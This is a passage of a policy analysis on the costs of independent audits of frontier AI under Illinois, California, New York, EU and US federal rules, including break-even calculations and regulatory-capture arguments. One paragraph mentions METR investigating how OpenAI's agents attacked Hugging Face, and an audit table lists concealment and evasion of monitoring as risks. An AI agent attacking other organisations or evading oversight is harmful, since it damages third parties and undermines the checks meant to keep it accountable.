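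| Moderate | $1 million or more | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| High | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| Very high | Several million dollars a year | Even fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading detection |

Only the first level was achievable when the paper appeared in January 2026, and it takes a few weeks to a few months. The paper recommends that level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A first-level audit includes a test of the company's model, but the auditor still takes most of what the company says on trust.

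Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, proposed that each leading company pay $10 million to $50 million into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. The amount is a proposed levy, not an estimate of what assessments cost. They calculated it as 0.05% of a company's capital spending and compared it with the average fee large US companies pay for financial audits.

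Computing can cost as much as the evaluators' time. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 of OpenAI's computing credits in six days, though it had planned to finish in two, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR used an OpenAI model to read more than 70,000 messages exchanged by about 1,200 agents. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the result a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. OpenAI supplied the credits free, so a comparison of fees would omit their cost. Automation may make audits cheaper, but only if people can trust the results.

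A developer has four further costs, which the estimates for audit engagements do not show separately:

- **Staff time.** Employees have to answer questions, find documents and help evaluators to run their tests. If ten employees do this full time for 20 business days, and each costs the company $1 million a year over 250 working days, the bill is $800,000. On these assumptions staff time costs more than a limited audit.
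- **Secure access.** Building a protected environment for evaluators is mostly a one-off expense, so the cost per evaluation falls as the company reuses it. Deeper access needs more protection.
- **Delay.** An evaluation delays a release only if it takes longer than the work the company has to do anyway.
- **Liability.** A critical report can become evidence against the developer, and *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* adds damage to its reputation. But *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that a favourable report can help a developer to show that it took reasonable care, and can give insurers the data they need to offer cover. Liability could therefore be a cost or a saving.

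Negotiations over a voluntary federal testing scheme in June 2026 provide some evidence on delay. The White House cut the government's period of access to a new model from 90 days to at most 30. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, called the change "a game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying releases, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. Some in the industry wanted only 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The Code suggests 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, for most evaluations, so on Sacks's reasoning they need not delay a release either. But a signatory may need different evaluators for each of four risks, and it has to find them first.

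### When a check pays for itself

Nobody can measure how many catastrophes an evaluation prevents. For benefits that analysts can't estimate, the White House budget office's *Circular A-4* (2003) recommends a break-even calculation, which shows how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost. The formula is simple:

> Break-even reduction in probability = cost of the check ÷ size of the harm

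If a check costs $10 million and the harm is $1 billion, the check breaks even when it lowers the probability of that harm by one percentage point, for example from 3% to 2%. The assumed $10 million is high, at several times the estimate for a moderate audit. The $1 billion is about the smallest amount of damage that counts as catastrophic under the Illinois Act.

Now suppose the check also delays the release by a month, and the company expects the new model to add $1.2 billion a year to its profits. The delay costs $100 million, ten times as much as the check itself. A much larger harm might cost $1 trillion, roughly equal to 77,000 deaths at $13 million each, which is close to the value per life that the US Department of Transportation uses.

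| Cost included | Break-even for a $1 billion harm | Break-even for a $1 trillion harm |
|---|---|---|
| Check only: $10 million | 1 percentage point | 0.001 points, or 1 in 100,000 |
| Check and a month's delay: $110 million | 11 percentage points | 0.011 points, or about 1 in 9,000 |

Whether a check can achieve these reductions depends on three more assumptions. Suppose an unchecked model has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing the harm, which is the UK safety regulator's threshold for an intolerable yearly risk. Suppose also that evaluators have a 20% chance of finding a problem the developer missed, and that the developer then has a 50% chance of fixing it properly. The check would then lower the probability of harm by 1 in 50,000, or 0.002 percentage points.

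For the $1 billion harm, that reduction is worth $20,000, a fifteenth of the lowest cost estimate for a limited audit. For the $1 trillion harm, it is worth $20 million, which justifies the check but not a month's delay. If the unchecked risk were 1 in 100 instead, the reduction would be worth $1 million for the smaller harm and $1 billion for the larger. The check would be worth a month's delay for the larger harm but would still cost too much for the smaller one.

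The result therefore depends mostly on the size of the harm. A regulator concerned only with incidents just above the Illinois threshold would struggle to justify a $10 million check of every model, though a limited audit might be worthwhile if the risk is high. The case for expensive evaluation depends on much larger disasters, such as an engineered pandemic. For harms that large, the probability and the delay matter more than the fee. Halving a $10 million fee changes little if the company also loses $100 million through delay.

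Supporters could easily abuse this arithmetic, because any check can be made to look proportionate by assuming a large enough harm. They need some evidence that the model could contribute to such a harm and that evaluators could detect it. They should also count false alarms. If one evaluation in ten wrongly raised a concern that took a month to resolve, false alarms would add an average of $10 million per evaluation, as much as the check itself costs.

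But the delay figure may be too high, because a rival may gain part of what the company loses. The Commission's toolbox warns against counting such transfers as a loss to society. If customers buy a competitor's model during the extra month, society loses only the difference in value between the two models.

The calculation also shows why a company may do less checking than the public would want. A company worth $100 billion can lose at most a tenth of the cost of a $1 trillion disaster, so its break-even reduction in risk is ten times society's. This gap is widest for the largest harms, where the case for checking is strongest.

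### Investment and small firms

NetChoice told Illinois legislators that audits would deter investors and that start-ups would suffer "disproportionate harm". But the Illinois audit applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates, so a start-up that earns $50 million a year does not need one, even if it trains a very large model.

For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, a $600,000 audit would take 0.12% of revenue. An audit at the highest levels, at $5 million a year, would take 1%, compared with 0.01% for a company with $50 billion in revenue. NetChoice is therefore right that a fixed cost weighs more on smaller companies, but even the smallest company covered is large. A developer with $500 million in revenue can still lose more than that, but its main problem is then the price of computing. At $2 an hour for a chip that performs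 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, training one model at the Act's computing threshold costs about $140 million.

More models will cross the computing threshold as training gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue threshold will still exclude small developers from the audit.

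The small-firm argument is stronger against the EU rules, which have no revenue threshold for models with systemic risk. On the same assumptions, a model at the EU's threshold costs about $14 million to train. If one $600,000 engagement covered all four compulsory risks, it would add about 4% to that cost. Separate engagements for each risk would cost $2.4 million in total, adding 17%. That might well matter to a start-up, particularly one with no older model that would help it qualify for an exemption.

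NetChoice also predicted that AI development would leave Illinois for states with clearer rules or none. But Crowell & Moring explain that the Act applies to any developer whose models are available to users in the state. A company that moved its laboratory to Texas would still need the audit unless it stopped serving Illinois, and moving to Illinois would add no extra duty. NetChoice cited no investment that an audit requirement had deterred.

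Its point about uncertainty is better, because an investor can budget for a $1 million audit but not for one whose content nobody knows. Illinois could reduce this uncertainty by issuing guidance while keeping the audit.

Large companies may welcome rules that their rivals can't afford, so a company's support for a rule is weak evidence that the rule is cheap for everyone. On the day of the June order, OpenAI called for mandatory federal testing before release and for independent audits. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggested that OpenAI had both genuine safety concerns and business interests, since mandatory federal reviews would favour well-funded companies and might shut cheaper Chinese models out of the US market.

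### Firms that build on the models

Most businesses that use frontier models don't train them, but evaluations may still raise the prices they pay or delay their access to new features. The California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025) predicted that companies would pass audit costs on to their customers. The worry is reasonable for the tools that bill concerned, such as hiring software. A $60,000 audit would add $600 to each client's bill for a small vendor with 100 clients, whereas a $600,000 evaluation would add six cents per subscriber for a chatbot company with ten million subscribers.

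Delay affects these businesses more than fees do. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues (2026) warned in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that even the voluntary federal review could delay businesses' access to new capabilities. A business that had planned a product around a new model would have to wait or use another model.

Soder and Oueslati counter that without outside checks, the burden of assurance falls on the small companies that build on the models. A car maker is powerful enough to demand certificates from its suppliers, but a European start-up has to accept a large AI developer's terms or do without the model. If 1,000 start-ups each spent $20,000 investigating the same model, the total would be $20 million, enough to pay for 20 moderate audits.

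The saving is smaller in practice, because the checks test for different things. A start-up that sells software to accountants wants to know how often the model gets a tax rule wrong. An evaluation under the Code tests whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and its results go to the AI Office in a Model Report that customers may never see in full. External evaluation might make the start-up somewhat less worried that a disaster will force the model off the market, but the start-up would still have to test its own product.

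### Internal testing with disclosure

Industry's first preferred alternative is for companies to test their own models and publish the results. This saves the evaluators' fees and avoids the security risks of outside access. Employees still have to run the tests and write the reports, so it saves less staff time than it might seem to.

A company can make internal testing more credible by separating the checkers from the people who build the models. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes a chief audit executive who proposes an audit plan for the board to approve. The auditors can examine the model, the system around it or the company's governance. Examining the model gives the strongest direct evidence of dangerous capabilities, but costs the most, goes out of date fastest and interferes most with releases. This supports the industry's view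 that model testing is the burdensome part. It also suggests that an Illinois audit, which can consist largely of examining records, should be less disruptive than an evaluation under the Code.

Internal auditors know the company well and can work all year, but the company pays their salaries and decides what to publish. Readers have to trust that the company did not leave out a bad result or misinterpret a survey. Anthropic, for example, misinterpreted a survey when it counted a missing answer as a "no".

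Under the EU test, internal testing counts as a less burdensome alternative only if it achieves the rule's purpose as well as external evaluation does. It might if the purpose is only to find flaws. If the purpose includes assuring outsiders, as it did in the Code's first draft, a court would have no reason to prefer internal testing at the second step, however cheap it is.

### Voluntary testing by outsiders

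Voluntary external testing keeps some of the independence of mandatory evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, supports outside assessments "where appropriate", with their timing and depth depending on the model and its risks. The developer can concentrate on the tests it finds most informative, but it can also decide that no test is appropriate.

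The pledge that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 goes further than this. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members. President Trump called the pledge "morally binding". It contains no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

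On 3 December 2026, the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of that month and to aim for a board review of their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If they do so, the Illinois audit will add much less than its full price to their costs, because they will already be paying for a similar audit a year before the Illinois duty begins. The two audits could still differ, since an Illinois auditor has to examine compliance with the Act.

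Opponents of the Illinois audit can argue that a legal duty adds little if companies are going to hire auditors anyway. But a voluntary pledge covers only the companies that sign it. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that selective participation puts responsible developers at a disadvantage, because they pay for checks that their rivals avoid. A mandate removes that disadvantage. When testing is voluntary, the companies that do the least of it save the most money, and they are also the ones the public knows least about.

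### The federal framework of June 2026

The US government's own alternative is also voluntary, at least on paper. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. As the text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), shows, the order works in stages:

1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks.
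2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is building will qualify.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

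The order requires the government to protect the developer's secrets and states that nothing in this part of it authorises mandatory licensing. Victoria Espinel, BSA's chief executive, welcomed the order's "voluntary and phased approach", according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026).

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from the public until 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" for users who had expected a general launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues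 from these events that the framework is voluntary in name only, because developers now know what may happen if they refuse a request.

The Center, a progressive think tank that often criticizes the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly objects that the president could decide in secret which companies may release a model. It wants Congress to pass a law with published requirements and a right to go to court.

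Just Security defended the word "voluntary" by pointing out that the order invokes no law that would allow a compulsory permit, and predicted that courts would quickly stop an attempt to create one. But the government did not need a permit scheme to stop Anthropic, because it could use export controls. Those controls and the request to OpenAI came before agencies finished the framework in early August, so they are not evidence of how the framework itself operates. They do show that a company that declines to take part has more to fear than the order's text suggests, so a developer might reasonably think it risky to refuse even though the law does not require participation.

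The framework saves a developer from having to find and pay evaluators, and it carries no fines or duty to publish an audit, but it gives the public much less assurance. The order's tests cover cyber capabilities, so a developer could complete the process without anyone outside the company testing the model for biological risk, loss of control or manipulation. Conner, who also wrote the Center's article, reports in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the tests are classified and that the framework was still unpublished in October 2026, so customers can't tell what a model had to pass.

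The framework's secrecy also makes it a weaker answer to NetChoice's concerns about investors and start-ups. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read the rules, while the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Start-ups can at least read the Code and the Illinois Act before deciding what to build.

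Shortly before the order, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued that developers should share models with the government's testing centre, CAISI, a few weeks before release, on a purely voluntary basis. It warned that any regulatory choke point would become a tool of political power. The summer's events suggest that an informal arrangement can also create a choke point, and without a statute, a company has fewer published limits to rely on when it objects.

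### Testing only models that add risk

The most promising alternative is to test a model only if it is materially more dangerous than those before it. Sacks said the federal scheme would cover only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", and the James Madison Institute also wanted to limit sharing to models with materially new capabilities. If a company releases ten models a year and only two are a real advance, it avoids eight of the ten evaluations. If those two also carry nearly all of the added risk, skipping the other eight leaves little of that risk untested.

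The second step of the EU test favours this kind of alternative because it costs less and may protect people almost as well. The Code already includes a version of it in the exemption for similarly safe or safer models, which makes it harder for CCIA Europe to argue that the drafters ignored a less burdensome option.

Somebody has to judge whether a model adds risk before anyone has tested it fully. The Code leaves this first judgement to the developer, while the federal order leaves it to the National Security Agency, which is more independent but judges only one type of risk. Either may miss a capability that appears only when skilled testers look for it.

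Small improvements can also add up. If each of ten successive versions is 5% more capable than the last, none looks like a step-change, but the tenth is 63% more capable than the model the company started from. A rule that compared each version only with its predecessor might never require a test. The Code largely avoids this problem because it normally compares each version with a model that has been through the full assessment.

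But the same safeguard causes the Code's clearest proportionality problem, because a start-up with a weak first model usually has no reference model and must look for outside evaluators. A less burdensome rule could work nearly as well. The AI Office could compare the start-up's results with the Model Reports it receives from larger companies and confirm that the new model is weaker, without showing the start-up those companies' secrets. The start-up would also have to show that its safeguards are at least as strong, since a weaker model that anyone can misuse may be more dangerous than a stronger one behind good defences.

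## State audit requirements and the objection to differing state laws

Since 2024, legislators in three states have put an audit requirement into four bills on frontier AI. Only Illinois kept the requirement in a bill that became law.

| Bill | Audit clause in its first form | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Yearly audit of compliance with the bill | The governor vetoed the bill |
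| California SB 53 (2025) | Yearly audit of compliance with the developer's own safety protocol, from 2030 | Legislators removed the clause; the governor signed the rest |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Yearly audit of compliance with the bill's safety section, from 90 days after it became law | Legislators removed the clause before they passed the bill |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Yearly audit of compliance with the bill | The governor signed it with a reworded clause, effective from 2028 |

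### California's two bills

When Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, the bill required developers to certify their own compliance every year. Later amendments added an outside auditor. The final bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million and would have created a state board to set auditing standards, according to *SB 53*, a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. NetChoice later complained that nobody had the job of setting such standards in Illinois.

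The audit under SB 1047 would have been harder than the one in Illinois because the auditor would have had to assess compliance with a bill that prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. NetChoice's argument that an auditor cannot apply an undefined standard of risk would have been a strong objection to this requirement.

Eight organisations, including NetChoice, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) quotes a passage in which they called the harms "theoretical" and complained of compliance costs and uncertainty about which models the bill covered. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered and that regulation should rest on an empirical analysis of AI systems, but his stated reasons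 did not concern the audit.

Newsom then appointed a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended independent assessment of frontier models. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, had no audit clause when it reached the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that July. The committee's earlier *SB 53* analysis (2025) records that the committee proposed one and Wiener accepted it.

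The proposed auditor would have answered two questions: whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to judge compliance. The second question dealt well with the problem that developers can make an audit easier to pass by writing vague safety documents. The auditor would have sent a summary directly to the Attorney General, and could itself have been fined up to $10,000 for breaking the law.

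The committee compared a developer that assesses itself to a student who grades their own exam. It accepted that the market for AI audits was immature, and delayed the audit requirement until 2030 to let the market grow. It also cited New York's RAISE Act as requiring audits, but the legislature had passed that bill a month earlier without an audit clause. The committee's footnote links to an earlier version of the bill, which may explain the mistake.

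California's audit clause lasted about seven weeks before amendments of 5 September removed it. The committee's September analysis lists the removal first among 13 changes made "to address opposition concerns", but the committee did not say who had objected to the audit.

The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. The Chamber's coalition wrote its July letter before the bill had an audit clause, and the three associations wrote their September letter after legislators removed the clause. The passages the committee quoted from the letters do not discuss the audit. The associations had opposed audits in other California bills that year, so they may well have objected to this one too. They still opposed the bill after the clause was removed because they wanted changes to its scope, penalties and whistleblower rules. Newsom signed SB 53 on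 29 September 2025.

### New York's RAISE Act

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced on 27 March 2025, contained the most demanding audit clause of the four. It would have required large developers to have an audit every year, with no delay for the market to develop. They would also have had to publish the full report, apart from redactions, and give the Attorney General an unredacted copy on request. Like SB 1047, the bill would have banned deploying any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and auditors would have had to check compliance with that ban.

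On 12 May, NetChoice, BSA, CCIA and other groups wrote to legislative leaders. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025) quotes their objection to a "prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime", meaning that developers would have to prevent harm before releasing a model. The groups were objecting to the bill's basic approach, which included the audit.

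The Senate printed amended versions on 3 and 9 June, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*. The second, Senate bill 6953-B, has no audit clause, and both houses passed it on 12 June. The clause was therefore removed within a month of the associations' letter, which is consistent with successful lobbying but does not prove it. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* reports that Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's other sponsor, said he removed its whistleblower protections because he thought they largely duplicated existing labour law, but it gives no reason for the removal of the audit clause.

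The bill no longer contained an audit clause when Governor Kathy Hochul rewrote much of it. In December, she proposed replacement text almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). City & State (2025) reported that legislative leaders won some stronger terms before she signed the bill on 19 December. In her approval message, quoted by Berman and Oberfield (2025), she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

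The sponsors' own announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), mentions "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms" but does not connect the money to any one change. Hochul signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

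### Why the clause survived in Illinois

In May 2026, Illinois senators amended SB 315 to add an audit clause that closely resembled the one New York had abandoned. Both clauses used a "best practices" standard and had the same number of items in the auditor's report. The senators revised their clause eight days later, partly to the developers' advantage.

TechNet still objected. At a committee hearing on 20 May, the day after the revision, its representative Ninia Linero argued that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). NetChoice made much the same argument.

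Linero's point about standards and certification was accurate, but the audit is less subjective than she suggested. The auditor must judge which deviations are material, but not whether a model is safe enough to release. Auditors under SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have come much closer to judging that.

The Illinois clause also benefited from earlier laws in California and New York, which already contained most of the bill's provisions, so developers would have to do most of the work anyway. Support for the bill from OpenAI and Anthropic helped too. Crowell & Moring report that OpenAI called it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country". In StateScoop's *Illinois governor signs AI safety law requiring audits of frontier models*, Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez specifically praised the audit, calling independent verification "an important step toward the accountability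 this technology demands".

The companies' support may have reassured legislators who worried about driving AI businesses away, but its effect is hard to judge because the House passed the bill unanimously and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, he and the sponsors mostly defended the law as a whole. Pritzker blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass similar legislation, and Representative Daniel Didech compared the law to the safeguards that governments had built around cars, electricity and air travel.

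Some supporters regard the audit as a first step. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, pointed out that a company could follow its safety framework exactly and still release something dangerous. He wants outsiders to evaluate the risks of models and judge when the models are ready for release. Opponents can reasonably cite this as a reason to resist the audit, since its supporters already plan to extend the requirement.

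### The argument that differing laws multiply costs

OpenAI and Anthropic both backed state laws while saying that they would prefer federal ones. Developers' objection to a "patchwork" of state laws has three premises:

1. A developer sells the same model across the country, so it has to obey every state that regulates it.
2. Each difference between the states' laws adds work.
3. The extra work does little for safety, because one good law would have been enough.

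The first premise is correct because all three laws apply regardless of where the developer is based. A developer could withdraw from the three states, but legislators estimate that those states make up about 40% of the US market for AI. The Constitution also gives developers little protection from such laws. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the cost fell on farmers in other states.

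The second premise depends on how much the laws differ, and these three differ little. They use the same computing and revenue thresholds and define catastrophic risk in almost the same way. Each requires developers to publish a safety framework covering the same ten topics, report on each new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. All three also ban materially misleading statements about these risks and leave enforcement of the safety duties to the Attorney General.

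The main differences appear in the table, which draws on the statutes and on Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Subject | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Deadline to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
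| Statement of who owns the developer | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Certain employees | None | Employees and contractors |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Where incident reports go | Emergency services office | Financial services department | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |

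Dougherty reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough, but the amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, contains no such requirement.

A developer can obey all three states' laws despite these differences. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets the deadline in all three states. New York requires the framework to describe the company's methods "in detail", so a framework written for New York should satisfy California too. The remaining work is mostly sending similar documents to three agencies and keeping track of changes. Crowell & Moring advise developers to run one compliance programme for all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine agree that the core duties match, but warn that developers still have to plan for each state's own agency, audit and whistleblower rules.

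The third premise is weaker because some differences between the state laws could improve safety. With a 72-hour deadline, New York could receive a warning up to 12 days before California does. The Illinois audit could also improve safety, since the other two laws provide no independent check on whether a company follows its framework.

The objection is currently stronger against possible future laws than against existing ones. If ten states each required a separate audit costing $1 million, about the lowest estimate for a moderately thorough one, the $10 million total would be 2% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. New York has also given its financial services department broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act, so even similarly worded state laws could impose different requirements in practice.

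Companies have reason to welcome states copying one another's laws. Tech:NYC, an association of New York technology companies, called the alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy" (Tech:NYC, 2025). On this reasoning, states should either copy the Illinois audit clause unchanged or leave it out.

### Whether one audit could serve three states and the EU

Among California, New York and Illinois, only Illinois currently requires an audit, so a developer needs only one to comply with all three states' laws. The auditor could also check compliance with the California and New York laws at little extra cost, since much of the evidence would be the same. A single report would then cover all three laws, though California and New York would not have to accept its conclusions.

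The EU is harder to include because an Illinois auditor need not test a model, so the audit cannot replace an external evaluation under the Code. An evaluation done for the Code could still save work on the Illinois audit. If a developer promised in its framework that outside experts would test its models for biological risk, the evaluators' report would be good evidence that the developer had kept the promise.

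A developer might hire one firm for both testing and auditing so that it has to explain its systems only once. But the firm would then have to audit whether its own tests met the developer's commitments. Using two firms that share documents, or separate teams within one firm, would be better, although a firm with separate teams would still have an interest in approving its own work.

The timing and coverage also differ, so a combined programme would have one yearly audit and several model evaluations that feed into it, including some on models too small for the Illinois Act to cover.

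### Mutual recognition

Under mutual recognition, each government accepts checks made under another's rules. Illinois could amend its Act to accept an audit done for another state if the audit covered the same duties and the auditor was equally independent. The Act currently makes such an allowance only for federal rules.

Medical device manufacturers, for example, can already have one audit that covers the requirements of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States, under the Medical Device Single Audit Program. The auditor checks the common requirements once, then checks those specific to each country. Each regulator can still carry out its own inspections and make its own decisions. The EU takes part only as an observer, so a manufacturer may still need a separate European audit. Since the EU has not fully joined a scheme for devices as familiar as pacemakers, it may be slow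 to accept an American audit of frontier AI.

Companies could choose the most lenient state if states accepted each other's audits. If Illinois accepted audits from a state that let a developer hire its own shareholder as auditor, developers could avoid the Illinois rules on conflicts of interest. US insurance regulators address this problem by letting a state rely on another state's examination of an insurer only if the regulators' national association has accredited the department that did it. States could similarly accept only AI audits done by auditors who met a common standard, which California's work on approving verifiers could provide.

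Mutual recognition would remove most of the cost of duplicate audits while letting each state keep its own safety duties. It would therefore address the objection to differing state laws better than removing the Illinois audit requirement would, but it would not satisfy associations that oppose all mandatory audits.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress can also override state laws (pre-emption). A federal law could replace all three state laws with one set of duties and one regulator, but it would also prevent states from trying different approaches. Illinois can now test whether yearly audits are useful before other states adopt them. A federal law that banned state audits without requiring any of its own would stop that test before it started.

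Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to begin considering a federal reporting standard that would override state laws. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in July 2026 that the FCC had yet to act, and doubted that such a standard would survive in court without clear authority from Congress.

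Their doubt is well founded, because the Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that a federal agency can pre-empt state law only if Congress has given it the power to act, and an executive order cannot supply that power. Developers were therefore still preparing for the state laws at the end of 2026. The New York amendments and the first parts of the Illinois Act were due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

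The states have also prepared for a federal standard. New York's regulator may accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting, but not for the rest of the law. Illinois requires any substitute to include equivalent audits, so the voluntary federal framework of June 2026, which requires no audits, would not qualify there.

Uniform rules can be strict or lenient. A federal law that required a single yearly audit nationwide would fully answer the objection to differing state laws. An association that opposed such a law would have to rely on its other arguments, such as cost or the shortage of auditors.

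### Divisions within the industry

The associations and their members disagree openly. TechNet opposed the Illinois audit requirement, although it lists as new members OpenAI and Anthropic, which both supported the bill. The Chamber of Progress says its corporate partners have no vote on its positions. In its July 2025 letter on SB 53, the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition mentioned "competing viewpoints in industry" and warned legislators against giving some companies an advantage over others.

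Companies have also changed their positions. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, arguing for federal rules instead of a patchwork of state laws. Anthropic told Newsom at the time that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk supported it. In April 2026, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told Illinois senators that aligned state laws could "help create a de facto national direction of travel". On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to fit the three states' laws.

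In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The legislation would also let the government block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

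Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk had all backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Trump's adviser David Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture".

### Whether large developers benefit from regulation

Regulatory capture means that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argued that industries often seek regulation because it can keep out competitors. Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) showed that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its rivals more.

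A large developer has a financial motive to support an audit requirement if it could drive out a smaller rival. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue and a rival with $500 million must each pay $5 million a year for a thorough audit. If the rival gave up and its customers moved to the larger company, that company would gain $500 million in yearly revenue. Counting revenue alone, a 1% chance of this would be enough to cover a year's audit. But the audit would take only 1% of the rival's revenue, so it is unlikely to drive the rival out of business by itself.

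Anthropic has been fairly open about its commercial interest. In its letter supporting SB 53, it argued that without a law, competition could lead developers to cut back their safety programmes, and that the bill would create "a level playing field". Anthropic already paid for such a programme, so it would benefit from a law that made its competitors pay for one. The public would also benefit if the programmes work. A company's self-interest is a reason to examine its proposal carefully, but the proposal may still be good.

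The revenue thresholds in the state laws are evidence against regulatory capture, because they exempt small rivals from the heaviest duties. The California committee that first added a revenue threshold to SB 53 set it at $100 million and noted that Anthropic had recently mentioned the same figure in its own proposal for transparency rules. Anthropic was proposing to exempt its smaller competitors.

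CCIA, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce wanted the opposite. They complained that SB 53 focused on large developers and ignored small ones that could build risky models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Their argument has some merit, and Newsom's expert group had also warned against thresholds based on a developer's size. But the change would have extended the duties to smaller companies, and NetChoice opposed the Illinois audit partly because it would hurt start-ups, so a legislature could not have satisfied both complaints without dropping the duties altogether.

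Sacks's charge is more plausible against Amodei's plan than against the Illinois Act, because the plan would let the government block training, while an Illinois auditor cannot stop a company from training or releasing a model. Large developers would probably have more staff to deal with the regulator and longer relationships with it, and might persuade it that a newcomer's training run was riskier than their own. An established company would therefore gain much more from a government power to block competitors' training than from a rule that costs every developer a few million dollars.

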